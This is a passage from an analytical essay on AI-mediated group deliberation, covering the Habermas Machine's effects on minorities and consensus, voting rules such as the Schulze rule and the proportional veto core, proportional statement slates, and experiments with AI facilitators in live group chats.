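where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The minority's weight is the sum of the weights of its members. A weight of 0.29 means, roughly, that the statement sits 29 per cent of the way from the majority's average position to the minority's.

First statements gave the minority a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group (29 per cent). After the critiques the weight rose to 0.36, as if the minority in a group of five had gained about a third of a member. Tessler and colleagues think that the first statement tends to appeal to the majority, so people in the minority object, and the revision then takes account of their objections.

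This is good evidence against the simplest form of laundering, in which the machine presents the majority's view as everyone's. But the result is an average over many groups, and the minority's view could have been left out of some groups' statements and heavily favoured in others. The scores are also rough, since differences between people's written opinions on this scale account for only 41 per cent of the variation in the positions they reported.

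A more serious limit is that the method measures only where a statement falls between yes and no. A bland statement that avoids the question may land near the middle and look like a fair compromise. The method also sums weights by side rather than by person, so the majority's weight would still be 0.64 and the minority's 0.36 even if the majority's came almost entirely from its most eloquent member.

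Some of the text may not come from any member. The LessWrong summary describes a session on compulsory voting that the developers published. The winning first statement mentioned possible benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, which no participant had suggested. By the end, four of the five participants opposed fining people who don't vote and one still dissented. The new proposal may have been a helpful compromise, but readers of the statement would have assumed that it came from the group.

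### Why majorities grew more often than minorities

Although minorities got at least their proportional share of the text, people's positions moved more often toward the majority. The majority gained members in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. This gap understates the shift toward the majority, because a majority has more members to lose.

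Suppose each member has a 10 per cent chance of switching sides, whatever the others think. In a group split four to one, the majority would then grow in about 7 per cent of rounds and the minority in 31 per cent. With a split of three to two, the figures would be 14 and 22 per cent. Minorities would therefore grow more often than majorities if switching were random, but in fact majorities grew more often.

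We can use this to make a rough estimate of who switched sides. A minority of 29 per cent is about one and a half people in a group of five. If every change in the balance was one person switching, about 21 per cent of people in the minority switched, compared with about 6 or 7 per cent of the majority, which makes people in the minority roughly three times as likely to switch.

Different rates of switching can occur without anyone being influenced. A person with no firm view who first disagrees with something most of the country supports may, by chance, give the more common answer an hour later. But the same drift should have occurred in the control groups, where agreement did not rise.

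One explanation is that people in the minority met better arguments, or more of them, since a larger side has more people to supply reasons. The citizens' assembly offers some evidence for this. Only 39 per cent of its members initially wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter, so supporters were probably outnumbered in most groups. If people had just followed their group's majority, support should have fallen. It rose to 51 per cent, which suggests that something in the content of the statements moved people.

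Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine could have added a slant of its own by checking whether members of groups whose statements leaned towards "agree" also moved that way. The estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so plausible values run from slightly below zero to about 0.25. They conclude that bias in the model doesn't explain the shifts, but the result is better described as inconclusive, because the estimate is in the direction that bias would predict. The explanation that arguments persuaded people also fits poorly with the control groups, whose members read each other's reasons in full and did not converge. Perhaps arguments persuade people better once somebody has put them together well.

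Another explanation is deference. The machine's text is presented as the group's common ground, so members may take it as evidence of what reasonable people think, or may not want to be the one who holds out. The team prize in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment suggests how strong the reluctance to hold out can be, even among anonymous people. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the ethics of technology, writes in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people who believe an AI is neutral may examine its statements less critically. In surveys after the experiment, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is evidence against the cruder kinds of pressure, but it doesn't rule out deference, because people who treat a majority's opinion as good evidence don't feel pressured by it.

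Tessler and colleagues looked for a simple version of this effect. For each group and question, they calculated the fraction of statements on the majority's side of the group's median opinion, then tested whether members who saw more of these statements moved further towards the majority. They found no relationship (effect 0.058, standard error 0.07). They infer that any movement came from the statements' content, not from exposure alone.

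That inference is too strong. The researchers did not assign exposure at random, and the rough position scores would make any real relationship look weaker. More importantly, the test compares groups that saw more or fewer statements leaning towards the majority, but deference depends on believing that a statement represents the group. Every statement in the analysis had the same label, so all the groups had the same reason to believe this. The result is also a problem for the researchers' preferred explanation, that the statements persuaded people. If so, one would expect people who saw more statements on the majority's side to move further towards it, and they did not.

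The shift might also come from caucus mediation in general. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. This suggests that a single text written from private opinions brings people together even when a person writes it. But this evidence is flawed because members in those rounds had also read the machine's statement. Agreement may also have been easier to find in the rounds that a human mediator won.

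This last explanation is probably right, because people converged when they read a joint text but not when they read separate opinions. But it doesn't explain whether people are persuaded by the joint text or defer to the group. An experiment could give several groups the same statement, telling some that it expresses their common ground and others that one member wrote it. If people who think one member wrote it change their views just as much, deference to the group is not the cause.

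### Do articulate members count for more?

The simulated election gives each member's predicted ranking equal weight, which is one reason Tessler and colleagues call the system fair. But equal weight does little to help someone whose ranking the reward model predicts wrongly. In their 2026 assessment, they accept that if the model misreads people who struggle to express themselves, the outcome may favour more articulate people. They add that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write most naturally in non-standard English or another language.

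A single mistake by the reward model can change the result. Suppose the driver on the charity committee wrote two hurried lines, one praising the hospital and one asking for the food bank to come first, and the model misclassified the driver as a hospital supporter. The hospital draft would now beat both others by three votes to two, and the committee would never see the even split. Members do rank the statements afterwards, which is an important safeguard, but they can choose only from texts that have already won a predicted vote. The developers made sure that no two drafts were identical but did nothing else to keep them varied.

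Length is another possible source of inequality. Opinions could run from 10 to 200 words, so one member could give the models twenty times as much text as another. The main text of the *Science* article contains no test of whether education, fluency or the length of an opinion predicted its writer's influence, though this test would tell us the most about status. The minority weights can't replace it, because a minority opinion may come from a professor or from someone who left school at sixteen.

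Because the researchers collected demographic information, they could repeat their regression with more and less educated members in place of the majority and the minority. Outsiders may be able to run part of the test, because Google DeepMind has released its questions and human feedback data. *Habermas Machine Dataset*, a third-party guide, describes the data as files of statement comparisons, preference rankings, position ratings and survey answers. Length should be easier to study than education, since it requires only the opinions and the resulting statements.

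During a session, a participant whose point is missing from the group statement can say so in the critique, but the other members cannot check whether some people's points are left out more than others'. As with the Delphi method, only the organizers have a complete record.

Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members how the reward model predicts they would vote, so that they can correct it, and having the system ask a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a more direct way to trace influence. The system would divide a statement into clauses and find the contributions that most resemble each one. It would then remove a contribution, rewrite the statement and check whether the clause remains. If a clause about getting the most good from each pound vanished whenever the surgeon's opinion was removed,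 everyone could see where it came from. Members could also challenge clauses that misrepresent them. The design is untested, and rewriting a statement many times costs money, but it would let readers trace clauses in the final text to individual contributions, which the Habermas Machine does not.

### Larger groups and later systems

All of the experiments used small groups, in which human mediators can nearly match the machine. AI mediation is attractive because it might work for thousands of people. Reading that many opinions is no longer much of a technical obstacle, because the best language models could take in about a thousand times more text at once in 2025 than in 2022.

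The greater concern in the 2026 assessment is what such a system would write. If a system looks for the statement that the most people will endorse, the easiest solution for a large, diverse group may be a short, bland text that says little. Outside raters found the machine's statements for groups of five informative, but statements for larger groups may not be. A statement that draws on a thousand opinions is also hard to check, and it might include some that no one expressed. Other researchers have begun to use the original statements to study vagueness. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tests a measure of ambiguity on about 70 of them for each of eight topics.

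Tessler and colleagues propose dividing the work. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, merge those statements in batches of ten, and then merge the ten results. People could inspect the text at every level, which would make the process easier to trace than a single large summary. But an opinion held by one person at each table would have to survive three rounds of compromise, and AI summaries often lose minority views in just one.

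Real decisions also give people a reason to misstate their opinions. Participants in the experiments had little reason to do so, because nothing depended on the outcome. In a dispute over a new road, a resident might exaggerate to pull the statement in one direction, and people who use such a system repeatedly may learn what works. The machine's developers say they can't yet predict the effects of this behaviour. If well-organized groups learn fastest, they would regain some of the advantage that the tool was supposed to remove.

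Other developers let AI systems supply the opinions too. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI representatives deliberate for their users, with 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions so far. Some representatives interview their user first, while others write an opinion on their own. Within each deliberation, the average similarity between opinions was 0.745 for those written without an interview and 0.649 for those written after one, where 1 is the highest possible similarity. In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Opinions from outside representatives, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, were just as alike. Even a mediator that weighed such opinions perfectly would be working with less disagreement than exists among the users.

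### Is agreement the right goal?

Several philosophers and political theorists object to the machine's aim as well as its performance. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but argues that a generator of consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement it produces, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality it assumes. As Zaghouani reports the argument, Volpe thinks the developers have misread Habermas, who treats the possibility of agreement as a precondition of the right kind of discussion and does not hold that deliberation should be organized to end in consensus. People who argue in good faith have to be open to reaching agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way.

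Palomo Hernández develops the same reading, and notes that Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in 2022. On this view, a discussion can succeed even if it ends in open disagreement, provided that people have tested one another's claims. The Habermas Machine can't end in open disagreement, because its procedure always returns a winning statement. Members also can't test one another's claims, because they never see them directly.

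Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in the 2024 article. They wrote that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view. People may endorse it as a "settled disagreement", meaning they think the process was fair even though the statement doesn't fully match their views. The 2026 assessment adds that common ground might be a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, which could set the agenda for a later discussion.

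This is a good reply to the claim that the machine must manufacture agreement. The even-split statement that the charity committee might have signed is an example, since it also records how the members differed. But the reply describes what the machine could write, while the training favours whatever people endorse most. The main measure of endorsement asked people whether they personally agreed with the statement, and someone could give the same rating to a statement that sets out a disagreement honestly and to one that leaves it out. Researchers would have to compare the statements with the opinions behind them to count how often the machine settles a disagreement and how often it conceals one.

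Sætra makes a further criticism that better statements wouldn't answer, which is that people in separate rooms who exchange texts with a machine are not deliberating at all. Sætra also points out that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. In the surveys, participants often said that they had learned about other viewpoints, which is part of what Sætra asks for. The developers accept that caucus mediation gives up much of the trust and empathy that can grow when people meet. They see this loss as necessary to remove social pressure, but whether it is justified depends on the group. Neighbours who have to keep living together after a decision may need trust more than a better statement.

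## Choosing the group statement: majority rule or a minority veto

The Habermas Machine drafts 16 statements at a time but keeps only one, so how far a group can override its minority depends on the rule that picks the winner. The machine's developers found that minorities had at least a proportional share of influence over the text, but only on average. Unlike some voting rules, the one the machine uses does not guarantee the minority some protection in every group.

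### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

The machine uses the Schulze rule, which compares statements in pairs, for both its simulated elections and the members' actual votes. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) proves that under this rule, a statement that beats every other one head to head always wins.

Sometimes no statement beats every other statement head to head. Suppose that in a group of nine, four people rank the statements A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by six votes to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four. The Schulze rule then compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its smallest victory, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains. The chain from A to C through B has victories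 of six and seven votes, so its strength is six. C's direct victory over A has a strength of only five, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A's direct victory has a strength of six and the chain from B to A through C has a strength of five. A therefore wins.

According to *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025), the machine's designers chose the Schulze rule because it keeps near-identical options from splitting the vote. A model that writes 16 drafts will often repeat itself. Suppose three members of the charity committee want to put the food bank first and two prefer the hospital, and the model writes three food bank drafts and one hospital draft. If members voted only for their favourite, each food bank draft might get one vote, and the hospital draft would win with two. Under the Schulze rule, each food bank draft beats the hospital draft by three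 votes to two, so one of them wins.

### A veto in proportion to numbers

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the Schulze rule is majoritarian. It can give a narrow majority its first choice however much everyone else dislikes it. Suppose five residents are deciding what to do about traffic on their street, and rank five statements like this:

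| Rank | Three residents | Two residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: close the street to cars | B: close it at weekends |
| 2 | B: close it at weekends | C: lower the speed limit |
| 3 | C: lower the speed limit | D: add speed bumps |
| 4 | D: add speed bumps | E: change nothing |
| 5 | E: change nothing | A: close the street to cars |

Statement A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the Schulze rule picks it, even though two of the five residents rank it last.

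Chooi and colleagues propose a different standard, the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) gives the principle behind it: any fraction of the voters should be able to veto the same fraction of the options. Formally, take n people and m statements. A coalition T blocks a statement if there is a set of statements S such that everyone in T prefers everything in S to that statement, and

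|S| / m > 1 − |T| / n.

The core consists of the statements that no coalition blocks. A small coalition can block a statement only if it prefers nearly all the alternatives, while a large one needs to prefer only a few.

The two residents who dislike A are 40 per cent of the group, so to block it they must both prefer more than 60 per cent of the statements to it. They both prefer the other four, which are 80 per cent of the five statements, so they can block A.

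No group of residents can block B. The three who prefer A to B are 60 per cent of the residents, so they would need to prefer more than 40 per cent of the statements to B, but they prefer only A, which is 20 per cent. One or two of them acting alone would need to prefer an even larger share. The other two residents rank B first, so no coalition that includes either of them can block it. C, D and E all fail because all five residents prefer B to them, and a unanimous group needs only one better option to block a statement. B is therefore the only statement in the core.

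The residents could find B without this arithmetic by taking turns striking out whichever remaining statement they like least, until one is left. Four of the five would get a turn, and B would be left whatever the order. Chooi and colleagues prove that a similar procedure, with people and drafts picked at random, almost always comes close to the core, and that the sample it needs doesn't grow with the population.

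*Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) notes that at least one statement always survives. This is true only because the members of a coalition must agree on what they would prefer to the statement they veto. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers two people who rank three options in opposite orders. Each can veto the option they rank last. If they could also veto the middle option together, even though they prefer different options to it, nothing would be left.

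The guarantee is modest in groups as small as the Habermas Machine's. In a group of n people choosing among m statements, a coalition of k people can veto at most mk/n statements, rounded up, minus one. In a group of five, a lone dissenter could veto three of the 16 drafts in a simulated election, but none of the four finalists that the members rank themselves. Two dissenters could veto six drafts and one finalist.

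The veto also protects a high-status minority, which on the charity committee would have been the surgeon and the lawyer. Because the veto makes influence depend on numbers, it reduces the effect of status only when the majority would otherwise override the people with less status.

A veto is easy to explain afterwards. If the organizers publish the drafts and the rankings, anyone can check that two of the five residents preferred every other statement to A. This works less well for a simulated election, where a model predicts the rankings. Revel and Pénigaud describe such inferred preferences as uninterpretable, so a reader could recount the votes but could not tell why the model predicted those rankings.

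### How the supply of drafts changes the veto

The strength of a veto depends on how many drafts of each kind the model writes, whereas the Schulze rule is meant to ignore duplicates. Chooi and colleagues defend the veto's dependence on these numbers. Suppose 99 of 100 drafts are neutral and interchangeable, and one insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under a rule that ignores duplicates. Under the veto, any coalition of more than 1 per cent of the group can block the insult if all its members prefer the neutral drafts.

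However, the mix of drafts can also work against a minority. Suppose the model had given the residents four near-copies of A and one version of B. The two residents could then veto only one copy of A. The other three could veto B, because they are 60 per cent of the group and prefer 80 per cent of the statements to it. Closing the street to cars would win, though nobody had changed their mind. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the drafts has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, among other options, picking people at random and having a model write a draft from each person's perspective.

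The veto doesn't prevent blandness either. If there were a sixth statement, that the street should be safe and pleasant for everyone, and all five residents ranked it second, it would join B in the core, since no coalition prefers enough statements to it. For such cases Chooi and colleagues suggest the Borda count, which gives a statement one point each time a person ranks another statement below it. The bland statement would get 20 points to B's 19.

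### Tests on simulated voters

To compare voting rules, Chooi and colleagues measure how far a chosen statement falls outside the core. They add a margin, ε, to the right-hand side of the inequality and find the smallest margin at which no coalition can block the statement. A smaller margin is better. In the street example, the margin is 0.2 for A and zero for B.

The main tests used synthetic voters. The researchers had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a statement for each of 100 imaginary American adults, based on a description of that person, and then rank all 100 statements as each person would. They gave each voting rule 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, and scored the statement it picked against the full set. They repeated this many times on six topics.

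On abortion, the most divisive topic, the average margin was 0.0008 for a veto-based rule, 0.0075 for the Borda count and 0.0108 for the Schulze rule. Choosing the statement with the most first-choice votes gave 0.0865, worse than picking a statement at random (0.0609). The veto rule was bound to do well, because the score measures what the rule is designed to guarantee. The Schulze rule usually came close, which is the more useful result. Its margin on abortion was below 0.01 in three quarters of the runs, but reached about 0.14 in the worst cases. The Schulze rule can therefore badly override a minority, though it seldom did in these tests.

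The researchers found that the rules came out in the same order in several sets of real rankings, including those from Habermas Machine participants, so that result does not depend on imaginary voters.

They also skipped the voting and asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement directly. These are the average margins on abortion for a mixed group and for groups made up only of conservatives or only of progressives:

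| Method | Mixed | Conservatives | Progressives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |
| Model sees only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
| Model sees 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0095 |
| Model also sees the rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0055 |
| Model sees statements and voter descriptions | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |
| Random statement from outside the set | 0.0700 | 0.1360 | 0.2205 |

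Chooi and colleagues conclude from the mixed groups that a language model's idea of common ground fits the veto core well. That conclusion is generous, because even when the model was given the rankings, it beat the Schulze rule on only two of the six topics.

The results for conservative groups are more worrying. Three of the four ways of asking the model did worse than a random statement, even though its task was to find common ground. The researchers had expected something like this, because developers train models to suit the general public and these groups differed from it. If real groups behaved the same way, a model could present its own default position as a group's consensus when much of the group would have vetoed it. Abortion was the extreme case, though. On healthcare, the statement written from the topic alone had a margin of only 0.0050 among conservatives.

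A language model also simulated these conservatives, and real ones might rank the statements quite differently. When asked to rank all 100 statements at once, the model often gave very similar rankings for very different people, so the researchers instead had it repeatedly pick the ten best and ten worst. They had also told it to write statements that bridged different viewpoints, and real people would probably have written more extreme ones.

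### Fairness built into the wording

A voting rule can only choose among finished drafts. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to make the statement fair while a model is writing it. They represent each member with a language model that is given that member's opinion. At each step, each of these models assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or part of a word, and they use this probability as a measure of how well the candidate suits the member.

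One of their methods produces a lottery over complete statements, with the odds set to maximize the product of the members' expected scores. This guarantees that no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to do better for its members. But the guarantee covers only the lottery. A 60 per cent chance of the food bank draft and a 40 per cent chance of the hospital draft may be fair odds, but the committee still ends up with only one of the drafts.

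When a group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson instead search for the text that is best for the member it suits least. They have tested this method but have no guarantee for it. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, they scored each statement by how improbable it was according to the model of the worst-served member, so lower scores are better. Their best search method scored 2.87, against 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine's original statements. But the search was optimizing this same score, and a different model had written the original statements. In further tests, picking the best of 50 ordinary drafts did slightly better than the search on one model's scores (7.4 against 7.8) and clearly better on another's (7.6 against 10.2). Choosing the draft that is best for the worst-served member may therefore matter more than optimizing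 for fairness word by word.

The score may also favour bland statements, because predictable text scores better. In a single trial using the opinions of 41 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, the search produced a general call to improve housing, transport, mental health services and roads, which scored 3.29. A statement from a version of the Habermas Machine included traffic cameras and tenants' rights, and scored 14.08.

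Blair and Larson also compared the models' probabilities with ratings that 42 real people had given to statements about abortion. The match was fairly weak, and it got weaker when the models saw only part of each person's opinion. The models will therefore probably represent someone who writes two lines less accurately than someone who writes a page, so this method may favour articulate members, as the Habermas Machine might.

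The method could in principle show whose score ruled out a particular wording, which would make the text easier to trace. But a language model polishes the text after the search, so the final wording is not exactly what the members' models scored.

### Several statements instead of one

A mediator can also choose several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that produces a slate of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. With 100 people and five statements, each should represent 20 people. The system looks for a statement and a group of 20 people such that the lowest rating anyone in the group gives the statement is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the process with the other 80.

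The procedure satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. In this example, it means that no 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below it. The proof assumes that a language model can write the best possible statement and predict everyone's ratings perfectly. In a test, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

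Fish and colleagues drew up a slate of statements from the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion, then asked another 100 to rate it. Of these, 84 felt their assigned statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. However, Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants liked statements from a simple prompt about as much. The procedure's main advantage is its guarantee, which depends on how good the model's predictions are.

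A slate of statements lets readers see where a group is divided, but it can mislead them about the size of each side. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives the example of nine people who share a view and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would make the sides look equal in size. The paper's system, PROSE, allots words in proportion to support, so the majority's view would fill nine tenths of the slate. On the opinions of 41 people from Bowling Green, PROSE scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, and four simpler methods scored between 2.54 and 3.06. A language model, not the residents, supplied these ratings.

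Readers can trace a slate most easily if it consists of participants' own words. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares ways of selecting participants' opinions, using data from real discussions on Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on those of others. No method was best on every measure, but a rule that combined balanced representation with a preference for varied opinions offered the best compromise. Hafid and colleagues also warn that rules favoring consensus can erase minority voices.

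A proportional slate of five statements also has a threshold, since it guarantees no place to a view held by fewer than a fifth of the participants. A slate leaves the decision open too, so the charity committee would still have to divide its £10,000. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto core to elections with several winners, which could help a group that has to adopt a package of measures, but not a group that needs a single answer.

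### Rankings that already reflect status

All these methods start from what people write, how they rank statements, or a model's prediction of their preferences. Revel and Pénigaud stress that preferences depend on the setting in which people express them, and that no method records them neutrally.

Suppose the two residents who dislike A rent their homes from one of the other three. If they rank A first to avoid trouble with their landlord, a private ballot may solve the problem. But they might rank it first because they assume a property owner knows more about traffic, and then a private ballot would change nothing. The Schulze rule and the veto would both treat the street as unanimous, and a slate would have no second view to include. The tenants could use the veto to block A only if they ranked other statements above it.

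Fish and colleagues have a model summarize each person's answers before it drafts anything, partly to reduce bias from writing style. This may keep fluent writers from gaining an advantage in the drafting, but it cannot recover an objection that the tenants never wrote down.

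## AI facilitators in live group chat

A facilitator guides a live discussion by summarizing, asking questions or inviting people to speak, which can draw out objections that nobody had written down. When an AI facilitates a group chat, the members still talk to one another directly, so researchers can measure who dominates and who stays silent.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments at Google DeepMind, with 879 people in total. Participants met in groups of three under animal pseudonyms and helped divide a real $7,200 donation among nine charities. Each group had three rounds, with three charities in each. In each round, members split the budget privately, chatted for five minutes, then split it privately again. The average of their final answers became the group's decision. Groups that agreed more closely had more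 weight in the payout, which gave everyone a reason to agree.

### Two styles of facilitation

The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three AI models that had only a brief instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared two sets of instructions with having no facilitator. Every group in the second experiment tried all three conditions in random order.

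One set of instructions produced a summarizing facilitator. It restated people's views when the group needed clarity, named tensions neutrally and suggested next steps, but had orders not to propose amounts or add arguments. The other set produced what the researchers call a principles-based facilitator, which watched for six problems:

- low effort
- drifting off topic
- one or two people dominating
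- agreeing without giving reasons
- getting stuck between two splits
- talking past one another

Each problem came with a remedy. For example, if someone stayed quiet while others dominated, the facilitator was to wait a little and then gently make room for that person. Both facilitators had to limit messages to three sentences and say nothing when unsure.

The researchers scored agreement on a scale from 0 to 100,

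score = (300α + 100) / 4,

where α is Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. They measured inequality as the variance in the number of messages that the three members sent. These are the averages per chat in the second experiment:

| | No AI | Summarizing | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the chat | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
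| Agreement after the chat | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Inequality in messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |

Neither facilitator raised agreement significantly. They had little room to do so, because at least half of the groups without AI already finished in perfect agreement.

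Inequality in participation also barely changed, and again there was little to reduce. Members sent about five messages each, so a variance of around 2 means a typical member was within a message or two of an equal share. Over 225 chats, the principles-based facilitator diagnosed uneven participation 277 times and chose to address it by inviting the quiet member to contribute 251 times, although it did not send a message after every diagnosis.

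The inequality figures also leave out the AI. The summarizing facilitator wrote more words than the three members combined. In the first experiment, Gemini wrote about 540 words per chat, while the three people together wrote 116. Participants in that experiment preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini, the two models that wrote the most, to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much.

### Feeling included

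Most participants in the second experiment preferred having a facilitator. In explaining their choice, 90 of those who chose the summarizing facilitator and 106 of those who chose the principles-based one mentioned inclusion. One wrote that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard". Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion because the distribution of messages had not changed.

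Participants praised the AI for including everyone, but they did not feel any more included themselves. Straight after each chat, they rated their agreement with "I felt heard and understood during the discussion" on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.5 without AI and 4.4 with either facilitator. Perhaps in their praise they were describing what they had seen the facilitator try to do, or needed a reason for a preference they already had. The researchers also write that participants trusted the process more with a facilitator, but their questionnaire has no question about trust.

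A facilitator could still help people in ways that message counts don't measure. If it repeats a quiet member's point accurately and the others respond to it, that member has gained something even if they never write again. To detect this, researchers would have to follow individual points through the conversation.

### How a neutral summary can move money

The facilitators may have changed the allocations groups agreed on, although they did not change how much groups agreed. The Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing one. These differences are sizeable, since the average charity in a round gets a third of the budget.

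Parisi and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators gave 18 possible differences, and a few could look significant by chance. These two differences would survive a correction for multiple comparisons, since each had a p-value below 0.001. However, the researchers compared only the final answers, so part of the gap may have existed before the chats began.

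They suggest that facilitators repeat the splits people propose, which can turn an unusual split into the starting point for everyone else. In one published chat from the first experiment, for example, three people had to divide money between two animal charities and a charity that houses orphans. A member called Bear suggested 40 per cent for each animal charity and 20 for the orphans. Another, Alligator, had given the orphans nothing but offered to change. Gemini restated both splits, and Bear said that 50 per cent for each animal charity would be fine too. Gemini then asked whether everyone was comfortable with 50/50/0, or whether anyone would argue for "a smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans. This turned Alligator's casual suggestion into a formal proposal, and the only alternative Gemini gave sounded like a token gesture. About half a minute later, all three members had accepted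 50/50/0.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Repeating unusual suggestions should push some groups up and others down, so this effect doesn't explain why the women's charity lost money on average. The facilitator whose main job was to summarize also had the smaller effect on that charity. A better test would have the AI restate a random subset of suggestions and check whether groups moved towards those more than the others.

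If facilitators do steer groups this way, the final record hides the AI's influence as well as the members'. It contains an average of three people's answers and no trace of the AI, so a reader would need the whole transcript to see which suggestions the AI had repeated.

The experiments do not show what an AI facilitator would do in a meeting where status matters. The members were strangers who knew nothing about one another's jobs, and they talked for only five minutes. The payout also rewarded agreement, much as the team prize did in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. No group had a human facilitator, so the experiments can't rule out that a person would have steered the groups just as much. Parisi and colleagues reply that the realistic comparison is a group with no facilitator, because hardly anyone hires one for a five-minute meeting.

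### When members know different things

Everyone in the charity experiments had the same information, and there was no correct split. A facilitator might be more useful when members have to combine what they know. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each person has only some of the facts and the group can reliably find the best option only by sharing them. Groups often fail because they keep discussing the facts everyone already has.

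Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 1,475 people in 281 groups. Groups of five had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With each good fact counted as +1 and each bad fact as −1, the cities scored 6, 2 and 0. But the researchers distributed the facts so that every member's own list favoured the city that scored 2.

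Some groups had no help, and others saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone spoke and to track pros and cons, but neither received any facts about the cities.

GPT-4o got the least active members to engage more, and groups shared more information as a result, but neither the AI nor the human facilitators significantly improved the final decision. A shy member might now mention a fact in favour of the best city, but everyone in the group had started out preferring another one.

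A November 2026 experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose among candidates for a university post. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each, but every member saw only some of the ratings. After each message, GPT-5 rated how much it would help to summarize, to encourage a quiet member or to argue against an emerging consensus. If one of these scored above 70 out of 100, GPT-5 wrote that message. In some groups everyone saw these messages, while in others each member had a private assistant.

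With either kind of AI, 56.5 per cent of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without it. But a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, and facilitated groups were also much more likely to be unanimous. Córdova and colleagues report unanimity as odds ratios, from which one can work out the number of groups:

| | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
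| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The AI therefore produced more unanimous decisions, and most of the additional ones were right. But unanimity was hardly better evidence of a good choice, since 69 per cent of unanimous groups were right with AI and 65 per cent without it. In 11 of the facilitated groups, no member had seen enough ratings by the end to identify A as the best candidate, yet six of those groups chose A unanimously. Only one of eight such groups did so without AI. These numbers are small, but they suggest that part of the improvement came from members being more willing to agree, even though the AI sometimes argued against agreement.

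Several differences could explain why decisions improved in this experiment but not in the one with the cities. The most important is probably members' initial preferences. In the hiring task, each member's information favoured a different candidate, so one person already preferred the right one and there was no majority for another candidate. Members also knew the exact rule, which was to count each candidate's exceptional ratings, whereas in the city task they had to judge how much each fact mattered. The AI's summaries in the hiring task listed the exceptional ratings by candidate, so a complete summary would have shown the answer. The hiring groups were also smaller, and their facilitator was a newer model that chose when to post.

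People rated the shared AI more favourably than the private one on all eight questions, and seven of the differences were significant. Some people with private assistants disliked that each member received different messages. When the messages are private, members also cannot tell what the AI has encouraged the others to say.

### Reflection before the discussion

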